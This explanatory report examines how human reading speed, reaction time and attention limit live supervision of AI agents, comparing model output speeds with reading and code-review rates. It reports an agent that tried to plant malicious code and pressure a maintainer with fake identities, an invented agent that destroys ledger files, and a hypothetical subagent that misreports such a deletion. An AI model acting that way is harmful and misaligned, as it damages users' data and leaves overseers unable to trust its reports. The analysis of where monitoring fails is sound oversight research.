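# Human reading speed, reaction time and sustained attention as limits on monitoring AI agents

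## What does supervising an AI agent live ask of a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. In live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. People have done similar work for decades in cockpits, power stations and factories, where a machine mostly runs by itself and somebody has to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform alongside machines, have measured how fast people read, how quickly they react and how long their attention lasts. The same limits apply to a person watching an AI agent.

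### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word). A chatbot does only that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "agent" in *Building effective agents* only for systems in which the model directs its own use of tools, rather than following steps a programmer fixed in advance. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

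*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the user's request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool request, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs an answer. Bolin calls the whole process, from the user's request to the answer, a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

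The program around the model, called the harness, matters a good deal for supervision. The law professor Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it. The email goes out when the program that holds the account executes the request, so someone could still hold it back before then. Whether the harness waits for a person's permission at that point depends on its settings, which the user can often change.

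### What the supervisor sees

The action stream is the running record of an agent's actions, their results and any text it shows about its reasoning. In this short invented example, a user at a small company has typed: "The nightly sales report has stopped because the disk is full. Please clear out old temporary files and get it running again."

| | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `df -h /data` | Disk 98% full |
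| 2 | `du -sh /data/*` | cache 2 GB, tmp 6 GB, reports 10 GB, exports 212 GB |
| 3 | `ls /data/exports` | README.txt, ledger_2019-01.csv, ledger_2019-02.csv and 93 more |
| 4 | `find /data/exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete` | (no output) |
| 5 | `df -h /data` | Disk 9% full |
| 6 | `python run_report.py` | Report written |

The screen also shows one line of reasoning between the file listing and the `find` command: "Old exports take up most of the disk. Removing files older than 30 days."

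The harmful command is `find`, which deletes every file in the exports folder that nobody has changed for thirty days. Those files are the only copies of the company's ledgers. This was in the README, which the agent never opened and the command also deleted. The temporary files were in the `tmp` folder, and clearing those 6 GB would probably have been enough to get the report running.

The command doesn't look alarming, because the user asked the agent to delete old files and it did. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop of the company's own coding agent into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent here does all three, looking around sensibly, deleting files and running a check that finds no problems. If anything, the stream looks healthier after the damage than before it. The agent has misread what the user meant, an ordinary failure that Anthropic's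 *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns about when agents work with less oversight.

The clue was the word "ledger" on the screen. A person who noticed it and knew what the ledgers were had until the next command ran to respond.

Real streams are harder to follow. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say an overseer has to keep up with the model's reasoning, plans, tool choices and tool arguments, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces, all of which is dense and arrives quickly. Some of it can't be read at all. In Bolin's samples from Codex, the model's reasoning appears as a short summary and the rest is encrypted. Any one line can also have serious consequences because, as Willison notes, an agent that can run shell commands can do anything the user could do by typing them.

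### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can check this work before each action, during the run, or once it is over.

To let a user check an action beforehand, the harness shows it in an approval prompt and waits for permission to run it. In the example, the `find` command would have stayed on the screen until somebody clicked yes or no. A person who watches lets the actions run and interrupts when something looks wrong. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that works "while you watch, redirect, or step away". A reviewer reads the record or inspects the finished work after the agent has stopped.

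Reviewing can repair some mistakes and prevent later ones, but it could not have saved the ledgers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm. Of the three activities, only approving and watching are live supervision.

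Users seem to move from approving each action to watching as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports figures Anthropic published in February 2026 on users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9% of turns against 5% for new users. This fits people who have stopped checking every step and now step in when they need to. It doesn't show how well they watch, though, because the interruption rate leaves out bad actions that nobody interrupted. The longest periods of watching are also growing, with turns at the 99.9th percentile going from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

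Live supervision is hard in different ways for approvers and watchers. An approver can take as long as necessary, because the agent waits, but the prompts keep coming. The approver usually also has their own work to finish, since with most coding agents the user is also the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking yes but stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A watcher is interrupted less often but has much less time to respond.

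### From seeing to stopping

According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight works only if the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it, interprets it correctly and is able to act, and the intervention is feasible at that moment. Someone supervising an agent live must therefore see a wrong action, read and understand it, recognise that it is wrong, and stop it before it takes effect.

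To see the line, the supervisor has to sustain attention and be looking at the right part of the screen when it appears, perhaps forty minutes into a run in which nothing has gone wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

Understanding depends on more than reading speed. The `find` command is only 45 characters long, but to understand it, the supervisor must know what `-mtime +30` does and connect the folder's name with a listing that appeared one step earlier.

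A supervisor has to judge whether an action is wrong, and expectation affects that judgement. Someone who has watched several hundred harmless actions has good reason to expect another. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, also makes the supervisor more likely to judge a bad action harmless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that monitoring needs some signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. The ledger deletion is bad but not unusual, so a supervisor watching for strange behaviour would let it through.

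Stopping an agent depends on reaction time. The person has to decide, find the control and press it, and then the harness has to halt. Deleting 95 files may take a second or two. Perez observes that a stop command that is seconds late may come after the harm is done.

Live supervision also depends on whether people use a control that is within reach. Perez describes a man who fell and was trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the button needed no expertise, so this was a far easier case than judging a line of shell code.

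All four events have to happen for the supervisor to stop a harmful action, so small weaknesses compound. If each event happened nine times in ten, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop about two harmful actions in three. An approval prompt removes the reaction time limit, since a refusal is never too late, but it doesn't make the other three events more likely.

### The vocabulary of detection

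Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a case of signal detection, using a standard framework from psychology. An observer watches a series of events and has to say which few are signals, the events they are there to catch. Here, the signals are harmful or mistaken actions.

If the supervisor stops the `find` command, that is a hit, and letting it run is a miss. Stopping the harmless `python run_report.py` is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events the observer reports.

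Those rates depend on the observer's sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer can tell signals from harmless events. The company's bookkeeper, who knows what is in the exports folder, has higher sensitivity here than a contractor who started on Monday. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. A bookkeeper who stops the agent at every deletion will catch more signals than an equally knowledgeable one who stops it only when certain, but will also raise more false alarms.

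*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers adjust their criterion to the consequences of being right and wrong. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people tend to avoid an emergency stop when using it causes a major disruption and a slow restart. In signal detection terms, such a stop button makes the criterion stricter, so the hit rate falls even though the supervisor's ability to see what is wrong hasn't changed. The paper proposes a control that only pauses the system and makes resuming easy.

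*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) mainly argues that a hit rate on its own can mislead. Say a supervisor catches eight bad actions in ten during the first hour and five in ten during the second. If false alarms have also gone up, the supervisor's sensitivity, or ability to tell bad actions from good ones, has dropped, but if false alarms have gone down, the supervisor may only have become more reluctant to press the stop button. If there were hardly any false alarms in the first hour, which is common in experiments on long watches, nobody can tell which has happened. The difference matters because a rest break might help with the loss of sensitivity, while a stop button that is less disruptive to use might help with the reluctance.

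The last two terms, prevalence and event rate, describe the work rather than the person doing it. Prevalence is the share of events that are signals. In the extract it is one in six, which is far too high for a working product. At one in a thousand, a supervisor who saw 500 actions a day would come across a harmful one about every other day. The event rate is the number of events, harmful or not, that the observer must judge each minute. If the six actions took half a minute, the event rate was twelve per minute.

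### Is a stop control a real safeguard?

Regulators and AI developers now broadly agree that someone or something should monitor agents in real time and step in before things go wrong, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026). The EU's AI Act asks for a "stop" button on high-risk systems. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, so there is more to stop than there used to be. People disagree about whether a person at the button makes much difference.

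Anthropic thinks a person can supervise an agent without approving every action. It concluded from its usage figures, which jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reproduces, that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. People have also caught agents in practice. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During a test of hacking ability, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer spotted the attempt. The review succeeded, but the reviewer was judging a proposed change that could wait, not trying to keep pace with a running agent. The institute said that in several of its cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

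The sceptics' case is mostly about pace. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight is hard to do effectively when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail, particularly where actions are irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing wears down the attention and skill it depends on. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require human oversight, which concluded that they lend legitimacy to algorithms by relying on a check people cannot perform. Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that it is an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Gaube and colleagues, who are trying to make oversight work, warn that a bad design makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of control.

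*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), a review of the field, found mixed experimental results on whether human oversight works. Remedies such as training the overseers or showing them confidence scores helped inconsistently. This is partly because "a person with a stop control" covers very different jobs. The bookkeeper might well have saved the ledgers with an approval prompt and a minute to think, but while watching the lines scroll past had, at best, the time between a file listing and the command that followed it.

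## How fast do current AI agents write and act?

The time a watcher has between commands depends on how fast the model writes, how much it reasons before each action and how long its tools take to run. Leading models in late 2026 mostly write between 2,000 and 5,000 words a minute. A single coding agent probably acts only once every several seconds, but a user can now have hundreds of agents working at once.

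### Output speed

Developers and testers report a model's speed in tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second. At 0.75 words per token, that is about 2,400 words per minute, while an adult reads English prose at around 240.

The table gives the same calculation for other models. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, measured three of them, in *GPT-6 Astra*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* gives the speed of Google's lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI published the two fastest figures itself, in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

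| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low to max effort | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 2,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low to max effort | 55–69 | 2,500–3,100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | 103 | 4,600 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 204 | 9,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast tier | up to 750 | up to 33,800 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 45,000 |

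Most people who supervise an agent see speeds from the upper half of the table. OpenAI offered its Ultrafast tier only to a small group of customers when it announced it in August 2026. The company said the tier was up to 14 times faster than standard, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol ordinarily writes about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller model, in February as a research preview for Pro subscribers. Anthropic's fast mode is easier to get. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it works in Claude Code and makes that model up to 2.5 times faster for double the price. If the full speedup applied to the 103 tokens per second in the table, the model would write about 11,600 words a minute.

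These speeds are less exact than they look. Artificial Analysis used to count only the time during which a model was sending text. It now divides the number of tokens by the length of the whole request, including the wait before the first token (*Comparison of Models*). It listed GPT-6 Astra at max effort at 71 tokens per second in late October (on its Korean page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*) and at 45 a month later. The new method could account for much of that drop. Developers' own comparisons can also differ from these measurements. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), but the Artificial Analysis figures for the two at max effort differ by about half.

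The conversion to words also works better for prose than for code. File paths, numbers and punctuation use more tokens per word, so an agent that mostly writes code produces fewer words per minute than the table shows.

### From words to actions

Much of what a model writes is reasoning that the supervisor never sees but has to wait for. Artificial Analysis measures this wait as the time to the first token of the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranges from 3 seconds at low effort to 200 seconds at max effort. For Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort, it was 232 seconds, long enough to write nearly 18,000 words at the model's measured speed. These waits were measured on test questions, and an agent will usually need far less time to choose a routine command. Still, a supervisor can spend minutes watching a screen where almost nothing happens and then have a few seconds to read what comes next.

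An agent's speed also depends on how long its tools take to run. OpenAI estimated how long Codex-Spark takes to complete a task by adding together the time the model spends writing, the time it spends processing its input, the time its tools take and the network delays. Faster writing shortens only the first of these. OpenAI discovered this while building the model and reworked the software around it, cutting the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and the server by 80%. Neither faster writing nor lower overhead shortens the running time of the tools themselves, such as a test suite that takes three minutes.

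Actions also vary widely in length. A model writing 50 tokens per second would produce the 45 characters of the `find` command in well under a second. It would take a minute to write a new source file of 3,000 tokens, and saving that file is also a single action. A supervisor checking the file would have several pages of code to read. The `find` command is only one line, but it can do damage before the supervisor has finished reading it.

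A model that writes faster may still take longer to finish a task. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 writes more than twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but it needed 44.1 minutes for an average task in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, against 19.2 for Astra, because it wrote about five times as much. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed, so they cover only the model's own work.

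### Turns and actions in real use

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people use Claude Code. The earlier one, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), reports how long turns last. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

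Very long turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the decline may have occurred because the number of users doubled in about a month, or because people returned from their holidays to smaller, better-defined tasks.

Turn length is a rough guide to how much an agent does. Turns get shorter when more capable models finish the same job sooner, and longer when users trust the agent with bigger jobs. Anthropic's definition also seems to include time spent waiting at an approval prompt, so some of those 45 seconds may be the user's response time.

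The later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), measures the number of actions and words of output per turn. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, along with 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four such turns, which would make roughly 40 actions.

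How much an agent does per prompt varies widely between users. Anthropic had a model rate how much each person seemed to know about the task. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert one. The agent took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions itself, and eight when the user kept control of the details. People who delegate more therefore have more to check after each prompt, though the experts among them are presumably better at checking it.

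Neither study gives the time between actions, and their figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate. Dividing the median turn length of 45 seconds by the mean of 10 actions per turn gives one action every 4.5 seconds, or about 13 a minute, but a few very long turns can make the mean turn length much higher than the median. For example, if five turns last 20, 30, 45, 60 and 600 seconds, their median is 45 seconds but their mean is 151. With an average of 10 actions per turn, that would be one action about every 15 seconds. The turn length and action count also come from different samples, collected over different months.

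The figure of 4.5 seconds seems too short. Claude Opus 5, at its measured speed, would need a minute to write an output of 2,400 words, or about 3,200 tokens, before running any tools. The average turn in the June data must therefore have lasted longer than 45 seconds, unless the agents were writing faster than that or several were writing at once.

A better estimate uses only the June data. Ten actions and 2,400 words per prompt average 240 words, or 320 tokens, per action. The writing alone would take about 6 seconds at Claude Opus 5's speed, 3 seconds at Claude Fable 5.2's and less than half a second in OpenAI's Ultrafast tier. If tools and network delays added, say, 4 seconds to each action, actions would be about 10, 7 and 4.4 seconds apart. An agent in the Ultrafast tier would therefore write 14 times faster than Opus 5 but act only a little more than twice as often.

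A fair guess for a coding agent running at ordinary speed is an average of one action every 5 to 15 seconds, though it might read six files in two seconds and then wait several minutes for a program to compile. The average is still useful for comparison with a reader, who would need about a minute to read the 240 words that go with each action.

### Agents that are still slow

Many agents are slow enough to keep their users waiting. Agents that operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard are especially slow. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded at 72.6% of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded at 65.7%.

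Models that mostly handle text can take just as long. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, at 37 minutes per benchmark task and Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort at 41.5 minutes, slightly quicker than in the earlier measurement. GPT-6 Luna at low effort took 0.6 minutes. The choice of model and effort setting can change how long a job takes by a factor of about 70, far more than ordinary models differ in output speed.

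In a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code, Anthropic found that users apparently stepped in 17% of the time because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The only more common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. A supervisor has plenty of time to read while the agent is stuck. But a 40-minute job can include ten seconds in which the agent runs three commands, and the supervisor doesn't know in advance when that will happen.

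### Many agents and long runs

All the estimates so far are for one agent with one stream of actions. Many products now let an agent start others, called subagents, and give them parts of the job. A person who could just about follow one stream then has to follow several at once.

Running subagents in parallel also makes turn length a worse measure of how much there is to supervise. If ten subagents each work for a minute side by side, the turn lasts about one minute but contains ten minutes of actions. Anthropic lists subagents among the factors that push toward shorter turns, so the amount of work could be growing even though the median turn has held steady at 45 seconds.

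In the largest published example among current models, Anthropic found in its own testing that Claude Fable 5.2 could carry on loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Anthropic reported this on a product page, without giving the number of actions or describing how anyone monitored them. If an agent took one action every 10 seconds, it would take 360 an hour and 8,640 a day. Twenty agents at that pace would take two actions a second, and a thousand would take 100. Real rates would be lower, since many subagents finish early or wait for one another, but even a tenth of the thousand-agent rate would be ten actions a second.

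A supervisor would have much less to read if they followed only the lead agent, which assigns the work and collects the results. But they would then see only what the subagents reported about their work, and a subagent that deleted the wrong folder while "removing old exports" might report only that it had freed up disk space.

A single agent produces more in total when it runs for longer, even at the same pace. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its most advanced models could work "for hours, days or weeks without intervention". It expected users to work closely with one agent in quick exchanges while others ran in the background. The turns Anthropic measured were much shorter, even at the 99.9th percentile, but they came from interactive sessions, in which a person starts the agent and usually stays nearby. Long unattended runs are more likely in non-interactive use, which the June study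 leaves out and which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

Some widely quoted figures for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete are based on how long the tasks take people. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that this figure indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs. An agent might finish such a task in 30 minutes, which would give a supervisor half an hour to follow work that would take a skilled person nearly five hours.

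## How fast can a person read with understanding?

A supervisor who wants to follow everything an agent does has to read it all, and the average adult reads English about a tenth as fast as an ordinary model writes it. Skimming can roughly double a reader's pace. But skimmers lose details and are slower to notice when something doesn't make sense, and a supervisor's job is to notice such problems. Checking code properly takes longer than reading prose.

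### The average reader

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. Non-fiction is slower to read than fiction because its words are longer. An AI agent's action stream, with its file paths and long function names, is probably slower to read than either.

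People often quote a higher figure, 300 words per minute. *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person's reading speed is slower* (Warren, 2019) reports that studies using very short passages gave results ranging from just over 100 words per minute to nearly 400, while longer texts gave results closer to the average. An estimate based on a few short-passage studies could easily have been too high.

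The participants were aged 17 to 60. Older people read more slowly, and so do people reading English as a second language, who probably make up a good share of those supervising agents.

Brysbaert included only studies in which people read for pleasure or comprehension, and excluded those that asked them to memorise the text or do something else demanding with it. Supervising an agent looks more like the excluded tasks, because the supervisor has to remember a file listing when the next command appears and judge whether the command makes sense given that listing. So 238 words per minute is a generous figure for this kind of reading.

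### What limits reading speed

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a few hundred milliseconds (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade), and the reader processes the text only during fixations (Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues, 2015, *Eye Movements in Code Reading*). At 238 words per minute, each word takes about a quarter of a second, roughly the length of one fixation.

The eye sees fine detail only at the centre of gaze, in an area about a word or so wide in ordinary print, so nobody can read a whole line at a glance. Readers skip some words but also jump back to earlier ones, and in ordinary prose 10 to 15% of fixations follow a backward jump.

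Reading speed is probably limited more by how fast people can make sense of language than by how fast their eyes can move. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compares silent reading with listening to recorded speech at different speeds. Earlier studies had found that listeners still understand well at up to 275 words per minute, much faster than people normally talk. The most efficient listening rate is very close to the normal reading rate. Listening requires no eye movements, so comprehension seems to limit both.

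Rayner and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They think it unlikely that anyone can double or triple their reading speed and still understand the text as well as before. Speed-reading courses have been marketed as a way to read faster without losing understanding since at least 1959, when Evelyn Wood introduced her training programme, and phone apps are now marketed the same way. An app that shows one word at a time removes most eye movements, but the reader still has to work out what the sentence means and can no longer look back at the start of it.

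### What skimmers miss

In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 28 medical students as they read short descriptions of patients. The students averaged 202 words per minute when asked to read carefully and 471 when asked to skim for the gist. The number of fixations per description fell from 83 to 38 when they skimmed.

Skimming saved time mostly by reducing re-reading. It cut the time students spent on their first pass through the words by 23% and re-reading by 76%. Careful readers spent only about a third of their viewing time on the first pass.

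People seem to deal with inconsistencies when they re-read. In another experiment, Soltan and colleagues gave 20 students single statements, some of which were medically wrong. One was that type 2 diabetes can cause "panda eyes", or bruising around the eyes. Careful readers spent 2.1 seconds re-reading a wrong statement and 1.7 seconds re-reading a correct one. Skimmers spent about half a second re-reading either kind, and the small difference could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that skimmers were not properly connecting the text with what they knew.

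The researchers did not ask the students to say which statements were wrong, so some skimmers may have spotted mistakes without slowing down. Still, the task is uncomfortably close to a supervisor's. The `find` command in the earlier example was valid on its own, and only someone who compared it with the folder's contents would have had reason to stop it.

In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) measured what skimmers remember. They gave 32 students two magazine articles of about 3,000 words each, with a little over five minutes per article, so a student would have had to read at 600 words per minute to finish. Each student could skim all of one article, but saw only half of the other and read it at normal speed. The students then judged whether 54 statements about the whole article were true. Other students had rated how important each statement was to the article's general meaning.

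| Type of statement | True ones accepted after skimming | False ones accepted after skimming | True ones accepted after reading half | False ones accepted after reading half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 83% | 28% | 67% | 29% |
| Unimportant | 70% | 40% | 61% | 32% |
| Inference from the text | 77% | 31% | 68% | 27% |

Skimming helped with the main ideas. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell true statements from false ones, was 1.67 for important statements after skimming and 1.13 after reading half the article. For unimportant statements, it was 0.92 and 0.86, a difference too small to show which method was better. Skimmers accepted more true details but also more false ones, because they were more willing to answer "true" to everything. If people do the same when they supervise an agent, skimming would make them more willing to believe that an action fits the task.

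Even the skimmers' advantage for main ideas disappeared in a second experiment, where the comparison group saw either the first or the second half of every paragraph. Duggan and Payne also review older studies with less encouraging results. In Masson's 1982 experiments, which used shorter texts, faster reading impaired memory for important and unimportant statements about equally.

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that skimmers spent most of their time at the top of each page and the start of each paragraph. Duggan and Payne think skimmers read a paragraph until they stop learning much from it, then jump to the next one. This is a sensible way to read a magazine, because writers tend to put the important things first, but a poor way to read shell commands. The `-delete` at the end of the `find` command made it destroy the old files instead of only listing them.

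Skimmers may also miss short words that matter. *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with GP-TSM?*, a study of a tool that helps people skim, notes that word length best predicts which words skimmers skip. They can usually do without an "of" or a "the" in prose, but the shortest part of a command may matter most. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files it would delete, and `git clean -f` deletes them.

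### Reading code

Many agent actions consist of code, which people read differently from prose. Busjahn and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 14 people taking a beginners' programming course and six professional programmers. The beginners read short English passages and short programs, and the professionals read only programs. Everyone answered a question after each text, such as what value a variable would have after the program ran.

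At the start of the course, beginners looked directly at 83% of the words in the English passages but only 60% of the names and keywords in the code. They averaged 52% for code over the whole course, while the professionals looked at 41%. The professionals also jumped around more, and they followed the order in which the computer would run the program more closely than the order of the lines on the page.

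So experienced programmers need to look at less, though how much less is uncertain, because the study had only six of them and most of the programs they read were harder than the beginners'. They may still read code slowly. Busjahn and colleagues report from their earlier work that code causes longer fixations and more backward jumps than prose. A programmer has to understand both what the words mean and what the program will do when it runs.

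Both groups could move freely around a page that stayed still. Programmers use this freedom when they read code. Busjahn and colleagues cite work by Uwano and others, who found that people looking at a program see about 70% of its lines in the first 30% of the time, leaving the rest largely for rereading. A supervisor watching text scroll past can also go back, but new lines keep arriving while they do. The same problem arises with logs, where an error message may make sense only alongside a setting printed forty lines earlier.

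Software companies have long had people check code for mistakes, so there are figures for how fast they can do it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers record how they work and review their own programs. Developers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

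That is one line every 18 seconds. If a line of code counts as ten words, the rate is 33 words per minute, about a seventh of the speed at which people read prose. Even at this pace, the reviewers missed a large share of the mistakes in programs they had written themselves.

Other guidelines allow a faster pace. A case study by SmartBear, which sells code review software, puts the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all, according to the account on CMCrossroads. Conley, a blogger, quotes a study in which reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Such figures can exaggerate the effect of speed, because people also go faster through simple code with fewer defects to find.

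An agent can produce code far faster than a person can review it at any of these rates. The 3,000-token source file that an ordinary model writes in a minute would be about 300 lines long, at ten tokens a line. Reviewing it would take an hour and a half at 200 lines an hour, and 18 minutes even at 1,000.

A supervisor only has to find harmful actions, not every bug, so code review rates are too slow to use as a direct estimate. Understanding a single command probably takes longer than ordinary reading but less time than code review. The `find` command has seven parts separated by spaces. Reading it at 238 words per minute takes just under two seconds, while a code reviewer would spend 18 seconds on it. A coding agent at ordinary speed acts every 5 to 15 seconds.

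### How far the reader falls behind

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, each user prompt produced an average of 2,400 words of output. Reading that output takes about 10 minutes at 238 words per minute, 8 minutes for a fast reader at 300, and nearly 14 for a slow reader at 175. Skimming it at the medical students' 471 words per minute would take about 5 minutes. At 238 words per minute, a typical session of four such prompts would take about 40 minutes to read in full.

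The next table compares this with the time the models need to write the same 2,400 words, at the output speeds given earlier.

| Model and setting | Time to write 2,400 words | Output speed as a multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65–71 seconds | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 seconds | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | 31 seconds | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 seconds | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast tier | 4 seconds at top speed | up to 142 |
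| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | about 3 seconds | over 189 |

People's reading speeds vary much less than models' writing speeds. The fastest of Brysbaert's typical readers is almost twice as fast as the slowest, while the fastest model in the table writes about 20 times faster than the slowest.

The multiples overstate the problem for someone watching an agent, because the agent spends some of its time waiting for its tools. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 takes one action and produces 240 words every 10 seconds, by the earlier estimate. Its supervisor therefore has about 1,400 words to read per minute, 6 times the average reading rate. The multiple is about 9 for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 14 for the Ultrafast tier.

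These figures are rough. The supervisor may never see some of the words if the product hides or shortens the model's reasoning. But the count presumably leaves out tool results, such as file listings, test reports and web pages, which the agent didn't write but the supervisor may need to read. In the ledger example, the important word was in a tool result.

An approval prompt lets the reader catch up, but it slows the agent. Ten actions at the Claude Opus 5 pace take less than two minutes, but they would take nearly 12 if the agent waited each time for somebody to read everything. A user who has been waiting on a slow agent may not mind, but one who chose a fast agent, and perhaps paid double for it, is unlikely to tolerate the delay for long.

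### Reading only the important parts

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, because most of what it does is routine. A supervisor who knows the work can skip over a disk-space check in a fraction of a second. To keep up with an agent running on Claude Opus 5, an average reader has to pick about one word in six to read.

Some evidence suggests that people choose well what to read. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne reanalysed their eye-tracking data and found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information, which improved their memory of the text. The professional programmers also managed while looking directly at 41% of the code.

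But "important" in the skimming experiments meant important to the general meaning of an article. Skimming gave no reliable benefit on small details, and a harmful action can be a small detail in a long and otherwise sensible piece of work. Duggan and Payne point out that skimming will fail if the important facts are scattered evenly or at random through the text. To skim well, the reader has to be able to guess what a passage contains before reading it.

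A supervisor could use a simple rule instead, such as reading only the actions that change something. In the ledger example, four of the six actions only inspect the disk, which leaves the `find` command and the report script. The rule picks out the harmful action and leaves plenty of time to read it, but it also discards the file listing, which contained the word "ledger". The company's bookkeeper would already know what was in the exports folder, but the contractor who started on Monday would read the harmful command without the only clue that it was wrong.

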